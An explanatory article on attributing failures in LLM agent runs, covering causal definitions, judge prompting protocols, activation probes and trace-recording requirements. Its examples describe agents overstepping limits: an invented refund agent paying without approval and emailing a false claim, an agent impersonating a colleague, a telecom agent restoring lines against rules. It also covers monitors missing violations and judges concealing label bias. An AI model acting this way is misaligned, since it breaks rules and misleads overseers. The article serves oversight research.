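# Finding the step that caused an AI agent's failure: constraints, dependency graphs and evidence from the trace

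## What counts as the cause of a failed run

Failure attribution is the task of finding the step that caused a failure, using the record of what an AI agent did. If several agents worked together, the task also includes identifying which agent was responsible. It resembles debugging ordinary software, except that much of the record is natural language and the same agent may act differently when run again.

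An agent here is a large language model that works in a loop. It reads its situation, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a database query or a payment function, reads the result and repeats. The loop described in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also includes a memory that is updated every round, so what the agent read or wrote earlier shapes what it does later. Mistakes also spread through this memory, because a wrong figure in the agent's notes affects every later decision that draws on those notes.

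A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run, and each numbered entry in it is a step. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such records as semi-structured. The recording software fixes the structure (the type of event, the model, which call belongs to which), while the contents are mostly free text. How much one step includes varies by convention. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts one piece of reasoning plus one action as a step, but other collections use smaller or larger units, so step counts from different collections are not directly comparable.

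A constraint is a condition that a run must meet, stated so that someone can check it against the trace. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) builds each constraint from a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, and an assertion, which must then hold. Each check gives a verdict of satisfied, violated or, if the trace lacks the necessary information, undecided. A violation is a constraint found false at a particular step, and *AGENTRX* stores each violation as the step, the constraint and the evidence. Some verdicts are deterministic, meaning that the same trace and constraint always produce the same verdict, as when the check compares two numbers. A language model that checks a constraint is called a judge, and its verdict may not be deterministic, for example when it assesses whether an email is honest.

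### A refund that broke four rules

The following run is invented. A shop's customer-service agent handles one request in eight steps.

| Step | What happens | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks for a refund on a $40 kettle | |
| 2 | The agent opens the order without verifying the customer's identity; the record shows delivery 45 days ago | R1 |
| 3 | The agent opens the refund policy | |
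| 4 | The agent notes "delivered 15 days ago" | R2 |
| 5 | The customer confirms the request | |
| 6 | The agent refunds $40 without approval | R3 |
| 7 | The agent emails the customer that the refund is within policy | R4 |
| 8 | The agent closes the ticket | |

The shop has five rules:

- R1: the agent must verify identity before opening an order.
- R2: a delivery age that the agent states must match the record.
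- R3: a refund more than 30 days after delivery needs prior approval.
- R4: messages about refunds must be true.
- R5: the refund must equal the item price.

In the check for R3, for example, the guard holds when a step issues a refund and the order record shows delivery more than 30 days earlier. The assertion is that some earlier step contains an approval. At step 6 the guard holds, because the record in step 2 shows 45 days, but the assertion fails, because steps 1 to 5 contain no approval. Step 6 therefore violates R3, and the evidence is the order record and the missing approval. R5 holds because the kettle cost $40 and the customer received $40.

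The failure to explain is R3 at step 6, where the agent issues the unapproved refund. Step 6 looks reasonable on its own, since the agent had noted 15 days and a refund at 15 days needs no approval. The cause is step 4, where the agent misstated a record it had opened two steps earlier. The false email at step 7 is a symptom, an error that only happened because of an earlier one. Blaming the earliest violation would wrongly pick step 2, which is a real violation and is never repaired, but a verified customer would have received the same unapproved refund.

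### How far the error travels

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) borrows three terms from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the state of the run, and a failure is a breach of what the run had to deliver. In the refund run, the misreading is the fault, the "15 days" in the agent's notes is the error, and the unapproved payment is the failure.

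One real case from Wang and colleagues shows how far the origin of a failure can be from its visible symptoms. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Those turns make up most of the trace but don't explain the failure. Wang and colleagues place the origin at the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory.

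Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs under a written protocol. In the 88 runs that came from one public collection, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, and a median of 5.5 steps then passed before the failing output came out as final or the run ended. For misread or dropped observations, the kind of mistake at step 4, the median was 8.5 steps, based on only ten runs. In 72% of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In the refund run, too, the correct date was in the trace before the agent wrote the wrong one. Wang and colleagues don't report having people check the annotations, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

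Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, using labels that a model drafted and two people reviewed and finalised. They marked three moments in each run: the decisive error, the point after which they observed no recovery, and the first observable sign of trouble. In half of the runs, the first moment had occurred by step 7, the second by about step 12, and the third by about step 16. In the refund run, every tool call succeeds and the ticket closes normally, so no outward sign ever appears.

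### Three definitions of the cause

If a failure involves several moments in the run, "the step that caused it" needs a definition. Three definitions are in use, each tied to a set of failed runs that researchers labelled by hand.

The most cited comes from Who&When, a set of 184 failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected from 127 multi-agent systems. Write τ for the run and let Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before t as it was and let the later actions adjust. Call the altered run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

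Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

that is, if the single correction turns failure into success. A run may contain several decisive mistakes, and the cause is the earliest of them.

Z = 1 means that R3 fails. If the agent had written "delivered 45 days ago" at step 4, it would have known that it needed approval, and an agent that followed the policy would have asked for it. Requesting approval instead of paying at step 6 would also have prevented the failure. Steps 4 and 6 are therefore both decisive, and step 4 is the earlier one.

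Zhang and colleagues say that, after a correction, the later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If this includes repairing every later mistake, then correcting step 2 would also produce a success, because the agent would verify the customer and do everything right from there on. Step 2 would then count as the cause of a failure it has no connection with. The definition gives a sensible answer only if later actions change in response to the correction and otherwise stay as they were. On that narrower reading, step 2 is not the cause, because verifying the customer's identity would not fix the misreading at step 4.

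The second definition comes from AgentRx, a diagnostic system published with 170 annotated failures. Its annotators first marked every failure in a trace, counting any point where the agent made no progress toward a correct outcome, including policy violations. They then chose the critical one, which Barke and colleagues define as "the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover". The agent in the refund run never goes back to the order record or corrects its note, so the answer is again step 4. If the definition didn't require the failure to be in the causal chain, the answer would be step 2, an earlier failure from which the agent also never recovers.

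Barke and colleagues also call this the first "unrecoverable" failure. Taken literally, that means the agent could not have recovered whatever it did next, not just that it did not recover. Step 4 would not meet this stricter definition, because the agent could have looked at the order again.

The third definition uses this stricter idea. It comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures recorded with the full input to every step. Failure is inevitable at step t if every valid continuation of the run from there fails, and the cause is the earliest such step. After step 4 the refund run could still succeed, because at step 5 the agent could reopen the order, see the 45 days and ask for approval. It could still do this after the customer's confirmation. Step 6, the payment, is the cause under this definition because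 R3 requires *prior* approval, which the agent can no longer get once the payment is made.

All three answers assume that the failure is the violation of R3 alone. Suppose instead that success meant keeping all five rules. The TraceElephant answer would then move to step 2, because the agent cannot verify identity before opening an order that it has already opened. The Who&When definition, read narrowly, would give no answer, because no single correction would make the run succeed. Correcting step 4 would leave R1 broken, and correcting step 2 would leave R3 broken. Anyone diagnosing a run therefore has to specify which violation they are explaining before they can identify its cause.

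### What hangs on the choice

Repairing step 4 would stop the agent from misreading records, while a barrier at step 6, the last place to put one, would stop bad payments whatever the agent believes. The TraceElephant definition fits the second purpose better, and Chen and colleagues strengthen that preference with a rule about roles. If a later component has the explicit job of catching an earlier mistake and misses it, the missed check counts as the cause. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier lets it through two steps later, so the verifier's step is the cause.

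*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the cause as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error left unrepaired at the end of the run. It excludes later steps that merely carry out, pass on or expose an existing error. If the shop also had a reviewer who approved the refund without proper checks, TraceElephant would label the reviewer's approval as the cause, while LongRCA Bench would still label step 4. Across the 1,140 failed runs in LongRCA Bench, a median of 48 steps follow the labelled cause.

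It is hard to establish that something holds for "every feasible continuation" of a language model's run, because the model might always, with some small probability, reread the record. A strict reader will therefore keep calling the run recoverable until some action makes success impossible. The AgentRx definition selects from "the causal chain", so an annotator must judge which failures led to which before applying it.

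The Who&When definition is the clearest about what causation means, but annotators assigned the labels by reading logs, without testing any changes to the run. Their guidelines told them to choose the agent with the most serious mistake and allowed "some subjectivity". In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that researchers across the field define causes by what would happen if something changed, but many then assign them by reading finished transcripts. They argue that this method cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. The unverified identity at step 2 is an example, though it is easy to rule out as the cause here because the run is short and the rules are simple.

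On real traces, the conventions sometimes pick out different steps. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which a web-browsing agent could not access some documents. The Who&When label is step 3, where that trouble began. But the coordinating agent noticed the problem and handed the job to a file-reading agent, which later tried to open a file that did not exist. Barke and colleagues therefore put the critical failure at step 33. Someone starting from the Who&When label would work on web access, while someone starting from the AgentRx label would work on how the file agent keeps track of paths. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. They chose the Who&When step in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When they chose an earlier step, the wrong assumption was usually already in a plan or a list of facts, and the Who&When step acted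 on it.

The definition also changes what a judge answers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers failures of omission, where the agent never does something it should have done, and labels the point where the agent gives up as the decisive step. In one set of airline runs, that point came 87% of the way through on average. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked for the decisive step without this definition, it chose one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 runs that had at least six steps, and matched the label in 6. Adding the definition to a second model's prompt moved its average answer on the airline runs from 28% of the way through to 73%. Some of a judge's apparent errors can therefore come from using a different definition. For example, answering step 4 for the refund run would match an AgentRx label but not a TraceElephant one.

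## Asking a language model to name the step

The simplest way to diagnose a failed run is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which step caused the failure. Nobody has to write rules or run the agent again. The prompt contains the task, the trace, a description of what counts as the cause, and a format for the answer. The answer usually consists of an agent, a step number and a short reason.

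The Who&When paper tested language models on this task in May 2025, using its 184 failed runs. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of these runs, which are mostly short. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and are longer. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names exactly the labelled step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. Naming the agent is easier because one agent usually takes many steps, so the model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

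### Three ways of asking

Zhang and colleagues compared three protocols. In the all-at-once protocol, the judge reads the complete log and answers in a single call. In the step-by-step protocol, it reads step 1 and decides whether the decisive mistake is there. If not, it reads steps 1 and 2, and so on until it answers yes. In binary search, the judge reads the complete log and decides which half contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half alone until one step remains.

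The methods differ a lot in how many calls they make and how much reading they require. For a run of 100 steps of equal length, all-at-once needs one call and 100 steps of reading. Binary search needs about seven calls and 200 steps of reading, because the text halves each time (100 + 50 + 25 + …). A step-by-step judge that stops at step k needs k calls and 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 steps of reading, which is 1,830 if it stops at step 60.

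The protocols also differ in which parts of the trace the judge receives. A step-by-step judge receives no steps after the one it is assessing, so it can detect a mistake but not determine whether the mistake affected the outcome. For a binary-search judge, each answer halves the remaining trace, and the judge cannot return to a half it has rejected. Only an all-at-once judge can compare any two steps, but it has to find the relevant pair in the full trace.

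In 2025, all-at-once was the best protocol for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and step-by-step was the best for naming the step, with 14.2%. Choosing a step at random would be right in 19.1% of the shorter runs and 4.2% of the longer ones. GPT-4o with all-at-once prompting named the right step in 12.5% of the shorter runs and 5.3% of the longer ones, so it did worse than chance on the shorter runs.

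The ranking of the protocols changed with newer models. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all three protocols on the 184 runs, using three models from 2026. Binary search had the highest step accuracy, between 31.5% and 37.5%, and all-at-once had the lowest, between 14.7% and 17.9%. But all-at-once answers were within one step of the labelled step in about 46% of runs, roughly as often as binary search answers. Models that read the whole log had apparently often found the right place but given the number of a neighbouring step.

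### Numbered steps, better prompts and newer models

Miscounting is a likely reason. The original all-at-once prompt asked for a step number but did not number the steps in the log, so the judge had to count. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment, and the judge named a step beyond the end of the log in 20.6% of the shorter runs and 13.8% of the longer ones. Numbering the steps stopped these out-of-range answers and raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 15.3% to 40.5% on the shorter runs and from 6.0% to 20.7% on the longer ones.

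Ma and colleagues then added the human annotators' guidelines to the prompt, including a rule to choose the first mistake if the responsible agent made several. Their headline result, a rise in accuracy from 6% to 24% on the longer runs, includes both changes, but the guidelines account for only about 3 points of it. On the shorter runs, the guidelines lowered accuracy by 5 points. Results varied by 3 to 5 points across three repeats of each test, so the guidelines had no clear effect. The definition of the give-up point described above changed a judge's answers much more, perhaps because it specified where in the run to look, which the annotators' guidelines mostly leave to judgement.

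Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 under the same full prompt added 10 points on the shorter runs and none on the longer ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic and reports the highest 2026 figures for a judge model used alone. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures for another model in the same OpenAI series.

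Step accuracy on Who&When, in per cent:

| Judge | Shorter runs | Longer runs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 | Who&When paper |
| GPT-4o, all at once | 12.5 | 5.3 | Who&When paper |
| GPT-4o, all at once, steps numbered | 40.5 | 20.7 | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-5, all at once, steps numbered, guidance restated | 45.8 | 23.6 | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | Jin and colleagues |
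| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 | Zheng and colleagues |

The rows are only loosely comparable. Ma and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer to the agents' task, though they found similar results without it. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs. If so, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.6 Terra by only one run on the longer set. Even so, accuracy has clearly improved. In 2025 the best protocol found the labelled step in about one of seven attempts, while the better combinations of model and prompt now find it in a third to a half of runs. Some of the remaining misses may come from errors in the labels, since Ma and colleagues doubted 14 of the 29 they reviewed.

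Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs built by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then planting an error. Deng and colleagues tested the three protocols on 300 of its text runs and got scores between 64% and 72%. Planted errors are easier for a judge to find because everything before the error comes from a run that succeeded, so the first serious mistake is usually the right answer, though it would be the wrong one in the refund run. Jin and colleagues got similar results on this collection from step-by-step prompting, but only 21% to 33% from all-at-once prompting. They used other models and a different sample, and differences in how the two groups numbered the steps may have contributed.

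### Why judges choose the wrong step

An early mistake often looks harmless, but later steps then start from false information and can produce failed tool calls, contradictions and repeated retries, which are easier to notice than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. In one of their examples from Who&When, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also go wrong. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the later steps.

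The same confusion occurs in the diagnosis of cloud outages. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) has a separate category for models that blame whichever component reported a problem. For example, a web service logs an error in a service it depends on, and the model blames the web service. *CoLFA* (2026) tries to prevent this confusion through its prompt, which tells the judge to distinguish the step that introduced an error from steps that passed it on or reported it, and to disregard errors that the agents later corrected.

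Such instructions address only the mistake of choosing too late a step. Judges also choose steps that are too early, as in the airline runs described earlier, where GPT-4o often chose one of the first two steps when the labelled step was near the end.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that accuracy also tended to fall as traces grew longer. They trained a separate model on successful runs to score how unusual each step was. They then gave the judge only the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with the steps that had called them and the steps they called. On Who&When as a whole, GPT-5's step accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 32.6% to 37.0%.

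Part of that gain may be unrelated to length, because the filter also points the judge towards suspicious steps. A longer run also has more wrong answers to choose from, which lowers any method's score. Opus 4.8 is about 2.4 times as accurate as random choice on the shorter runs and about 9 times on the longer ones. The drop in its raw score therefore doesn't prove that it had trouble following the longer text.

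A judge may also infer a cause from the order of events or the wording of a step, without checking it against the rest of the trace. In the refund run, the customer's confirmation comes directly before the payment, but it isn't why the payment is wrong. Shortcuts like these can still produce good scores. On the data in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a rule that always names the last step matches 67% to 96% of the labels.

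In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how much judges depend on surface cues. In two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*, a classifier that saw only the reasoning in a single step at a time found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, which revealed the error's position. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps to move this cue, judges trained on the labels lost between 31 and 99 points, while judges working from a prompt alone lost at most 9. Surface cues can therefore explain much of what trained judges achieve on such data, but the evidence that they mislead prompted judges is weaker.

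The reason a judge gives for its answer doesn't help much in telling the two apart. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models as judges choosing between two responses. GPT-4o picked a response 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown" than when the labels were swapped. The models almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. These judges were not reading traces, but the result is a reason to check a judge's explanation against the trace before relying on it.

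### What the model's activations contain

When a model answers incorrectly, it might have no information about which step was wrong, or it might contain that information but not use it in its answer. Zheng and colleagues investigated this in October 2026 by testing seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the Who&When runs.

They passed each trace through the model and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes, at the last token of every step. They did this at two points in each layer. They then trained a probe, which is a simple linear classifier, to tell the labelled step from the others. For the activations x of one step, the probe computes

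s(x) = w · x̂ + b,

where x̂ is x rescaled to a common range and the training runs determine w and b. In a new run, the step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

On the shorter runs, the probes identified the labelled step in 36.5% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the model. The best of three prompting methods reached 11.1% to 23.8% with the same models. On the longer runs, the probes reached 17.9% to 28.6% and the best prompting method reached 3.6% to 17.9%. Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

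They then tried to close the gap by changing the model's computation, a method they call grafting. It works on attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one place in the text to another. Some heads concentrate on the labelled step just before the model answers, and others contribute most to the step number the model outputs. Grafting takes a vote among up to five heads from the first group and adds a signal for the winning number to heads in the second group. Selecting the heads requires labelled runs, but the run being diagnosed needs no label. Grafting beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and run type. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 34.9% on the shorter runs and from 7.1% to 25.0% on the longer ones.

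Whether the models "know" the cause is less certain. The probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted models were not, so the probe may have learned where labelled steps tend to occur or how they are worded. A classifier trained on position or wording alone would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one. The models also process text from left to right, so the activations at the end of step 4 contain no information about later steps. A probe on those activations can recognise a step that looks like a mistake, but it can't use the later failure to work out which mistake mattered.

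Jin and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained a larger classifier on the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model from a separate collection of runs, then tested it on Who&When. It scored 45.4% on the shorter runs and 33.3% on the longer ones, while the better of two prompts to the same model scored 32.3% and 17.2%. A quirk of the Who&When labels is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But without training, the activations only weakly separated the labelled step from the others. Neither experiment covers commercial models such as Opus 4.8, whose activations outsiders cannot read.

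### Four answers to the refund run

Suppose we give a judge the eight steps of the refund run and the shop's rules, and ask which step caused the failure. Under the Who&When definition, the answer is step 4, where the agent noted 15 days instead of 45, but a judge could plausibly give three other answers.

A step-by-step judge may well stop at step 2, because the agent opens the order there without verifying the customer's identity, which clearly breaks R1, and the judge has not yet reached the payment. It would finish after two calls, before reaching the step with the misreading.

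An all-at-once judge will find step 4 if it compares the agent's note with the order record in step 2. Otherwise, the note looks unremarkable and the later steps stand out. In step 6 the agent issues the refund without approval, so a judge that confuses the failure with its cause will choose that step. A judge looking for false statements may choose step 7, which contains the most explicit one, an email saying that the refund is within policy.

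In binary search, the judge first chooses whether the mistake is in steps 1 to 4 or steps 5 to 8. The payment and the email are both in the second half, and a judge that chooses that half can no longer answer step 4. If it correctly chooses the first half and then steps 3 and 4, the last call shows it only the agent opening the policy and noting "delivered 15 days ago". That call leaves out the order record, so the judge cannot see that the note is false and could pick step 4 only by guessing.

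The same judge can also give different answers when asked twice. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its text and normally draws one at random. Suppose it gives step 4 a probability of 0.4, step 6 a probability of 0.3, step 2 a probability of 0.2 and step 7 a probability of 0.1. Two independent queries agree with probability

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30,

so they disagree 70% of the time. Asking many times and taking the most common answer would settle on step 4. If the probabilities for steps 4 and 6 were swapped, it would settle just as firmly on step 6.

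Measured results vary too. Jin and colleagues ran each protocol three times, and GPT-5.6 Luna's all-at-once accuracy on the longer agent runs had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The open model Qwen3.5-27B's score did not change. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) queries each judge three times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Deng and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always takes the most probable continuation. This removes the random draw, but the answer still depends on how the prompt presents the trace, as the effect of numbering the steps shows.

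## What the trace must record before a verdict can rest on it

A judge can check the agent's note at step 4 against the order record only if the log contains the order record. Many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it read, and neither a better prompt nor a program can make up for the missing information.

### What the agent read, called and got back

The note "delivered 15 days ago" could have at least three causes. The order tool may have returned 45 days, which the agent misread, as happened in the refund run. A faulty tool may have returned 15 days, which the agent copied correctly. Or the software that assembles the agent's prompt may have dropped the order record to make room for the refund policy, leaving the agent to guess. The messages can be identical in all three cases, but each case needs a repair in a different place. To let an investigator tell them apart, the log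 must include the tool's result at step 2 and the model's full input at step 4.

TraceElephant has both. Chen and colleagues placed software between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response. For each step, they recorded which agent acted, its complete input and its output. For each tool call, they recorded the tool's name, arguments, result and status. For each run, they kept the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. They withheld some of these fields from a judge that could look up parts of the trace and had the correct answer to the task.

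| Trace given to the judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the information about the run as a whole | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, a relative improvement of 76%. A judge that read the trace in a single call improved about as much, from 16% to 28%. Even with everything available, the better judge named the wrong step in seven out of ten runs, so missing records explain only part of the difficulty. They do affect the Who&When scores, because those logs contain only outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures from these logs.

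The trace must record tool arguments because the same command can be harmless on one file and forbidden on another. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. In a test on 152 runs, it found 69 of the 72 that broke a rule. It found only 46 when it was prevented from picking out the values inside each call.

A call and its result also need separate entries, joined by an identifier. The call at step 6 shows that the agent asked for a payment, but the payment service could have refused it. If the agent had then tried again, the log would contain two calls, and without an identifier nobody could tell which had succeeded. In *AgentTriage*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected a diagnostic system to five agent frameworks and found that three supply such an identifier. For the other two, the recording software has to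 create one, so the link is only as reliable as that software.

The log should also record where each value came from. The $40 that the agent pays at step 6 matches the customer's request, but it would also match a $40 price in the order record, so matching text is not enough to identify the source. The source matters because an agent that takes the amount from the request will overpay a customer who exaggerates. AgentTriage accepts a source for a value only if the recording software detected a particular field passing into a particular argument.

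The final answer is a poor substitute for these records. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which presents a set of agent tests built from telemetry logs, analyzes 216 failed runs. The final answer alone was enough for a complete diagnosis in 14. In the other 202, the linked record of tool calls and intermediate steps revealed further failures.

### Facts outside the conversation

Some rules depend on facts that the agent never encounters. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a planning document that HR has put there temporarily and that only HR and management may see. Nothing in the folder listing or the file reveals this restriction, so the assistant shares all three files and breaks a company rule.

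Wu and Gong wrote 60 such cases and ran five models on each. The models broke the rule in 286 of the 300 runs. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt, without the facts about particular files and people, reduced the violations to 122. Anyone checking the run afterwards is also limited if those facts are missing. On the completed traces, including matched harmless cases, a checker limited to visible content classified 68.8% correctly and caught about 40% of the violations. A checker with access to the company's records on documents and contacts classified 93.0% correctly. The 93.0% was measured under favourable conditions, since the records were complete and Wu and Gong designed the checks to cover their own eight types of violation. When its records are incomplete, their checker can return "indeterminate" and ask for clarification.

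A diagnosis therefore needs the relevant state of the outside world as it was during the run. Looking it up later is risky because HR may have since moved the file or lifted the restriction.

The stored state can also be wrong. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, distinguishes what a record shows from what is true. In 32 recorded runs, a telecom agent read that a phone line's contract had ended. The rules forbade restoring a line after its contract ended, but the agent then restored it in 30 of the runs, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. The log is enough to establish that the agent acted against the record, but not that the contract had really ended. R2 avoids this problem because it requires the stated delivery age to match the record, whether or not the record is right.

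### The agent's own explanation

Agents often explain their actions in the log, but an explanation doesn't establish the cause. If the agent in the refund run had written "refunding because the customer confirmed" just before the payment, the log would show that the agent wrote the sentence, but not that the confirmation led to the payment. The explanations from the judges swayed by the "expert" label were unreliable in the same way.

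*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes storing an agent's account of its reasoning as a document with no causal arrows to or from other events. The proposal is part of a design for recording systems of several agents, which nobody has yet built or tested. Applied literally, this rule would discard too much, because written reasoning often stays in the agent's context and influences later steps. The note at step 4 is false, but it still led to the payment. A log can record that the note was part of the input to step 6 without treating its content as true.

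The design also limits what an investigator may claim from each kind of evidence. An ordinary trace supports only hypotheses. A sealed trace with proof that no entries are missing supports a description of what it recorded. To make a claim about causes, the investigator also needs a replay in which the suspected event does not happen. To name the responsible person or company, the investigator needs independent records from separate organisations as well.

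### What a missing entry means

Many violations are omissions. R3 fails at step 6 because steps 1 to 5 contain no approval, but this conclusion is sound only if the log would have recorded any approval. A manager might have given it by phone. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) describes the same problem when an agent reserves network capacity and then changes its plan. If the log contains no release of the old reservation, an operator cannot tell whether the agent failed to release it or the system failed to record the release.

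VIGIL assumes that the trace is complete, so it treats any event missing from the trace as one that did not happen. Li and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a run where the agent called a script named *secure_archive.py*. The script wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required an integrity check in between. The trace recorded only the call to the script, not the write and deletion inside it, so the monitor had nothing to compare with the rule and missed the violation.

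One remedy is to record why an entry is missing. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends separate labels for a search that found nothing, an unavailable instrument, a lack of access and a failed collection. An empty error log is a good sign only if the software that writes to it was working. The trace format in *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) marks each field as observed, derived from other fields or unknown, and keeps unknown fields marked as unknown.

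HANSARD numbers the entries from each recording point, so a jump from entry 5 to entry 7 shows that entry 6 is missing. The numbering would not have helped with the archive script, because the script's internal actions never passed a recording point and so left no gap.

When the evidence is missing, "unknown" is the only answer that is certain not to be wrong. Huang gives a general proof. Let q(z) be the log of run z, and let f(z) = 1 if the run broke the rule and 0 if it did not. A checker that reads only the log computes some function h(q(z)). If two runs have the same log, q(z) = q(z′), but only one broke the rule, f(z) ≠ f(z′), then h gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. This holds whether the checker is a program or a language model, however capable it is.

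### Observation first, policy second

AgentTriage puts this into practice for security incidents. Its first stage uses only recorded events to establish which sensitive operation was involved, with what arguments, and whether the agent attempted it, completed it, failed or was blocked. A policy written before the run then determines whether the operation was allowed. Separating the stages keeps investigators from filling gaps in the record with what they expected to happen. For example, if the trace had no result for the payment at step 6, AgentTriage would report an attempted payment, even if everyone expected it to have gone through.

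Combining the two stages gives seven possible outcomes. Ying and colleagues call a forbidden operation an attack, though the refund run involves no attacker.

| Outcome | How the refund run would have to go |
|---|---|
| Harmless, no sensitive operation | The agent closes the ticket without paying |
| Authorised operation executed | The agent gets approval and pays |
| Attack blocked | A control stops the unapproved payment |
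| Attack attempted | The agent tries to pay without approval, and the payment service returns an error |
| Attack executed | The agent pays without approval |
| Execution failure | The agent has approval, but the payment service returns an error |
| Unknown | The log lacks a record needed to decide |

In the fourth and sixth rows the payment fails in the same way, and only the policy makes the outcomes different.

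Ying and colleagues tested AgentTriage on 120 staged cases that people had labelled. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it identified the right operation, status, arguments, outcome and supporting events. AgentTriage was correct in 85.8% of cases, compared with 68.3% for a language model given the same records and answer format. AgentTriage supplied 96.6% of the required evidence, and 3.6% of its claims lacked support. When Ying and colleagues removed the stage that checks each claim against its evidence, the share of unsupported claims rose by 8.6 percentage points.

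The diagnosis uses no language model, so its result is deterministic. Ying and colleagues point out that a reproducible result can still be incomplete. If the refund went through a payment system that nobody had connected to the log, the run could be judged harmless every time. The test policies also concerned operations that a program can recognise, such as writing to a protected file. R4, which requires messages to be true, would be harder to check this way.

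### Pairing each violation with its record

A more general version of the idea appeared in September 2026. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, introduces diagnostic contracts, each of which states what counts as a violation and which record can establish it. Han wrote contracts for four ways in which agents can mishandle shared information:

| Violation | Record that can establish it |
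|---|---|
| Information an agent needed never reached it | The input that the agent actually received |
| The system accepted or weighted evidence against its own rules | The decision to accept it, and the origin of each report |
| The system lost or overwrote an accepted item | The shared state before and after the update |
| The system did not carry out a correct decision | The submitted action and its receipt |

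Let E be the available records and W(E) the set of all complete runs that could have produced them. The verdict is

- violated, if every run in W(E) breaks the rule;
- satisfied, if no run in W(E) breaks it;
- undecided, if some do and some don't.

Han calls the possible verdicts "supported", "ruled out" and "unknown". Removing records can only enlarge W(E), since fewer records rule out fewer runs. Losing records can therefore make a definite verdict undecided, but can never reverse it.

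Under Han's rule, a missing record does not show that an event didn't happen. A contract can conclude that an event didn't happen only from a log known to be complete for that kind of event. For R3, that is a complete log of approvals. VIGIL assumes that the whole trace is complete, which is simpler but fails if any part is incomplete.

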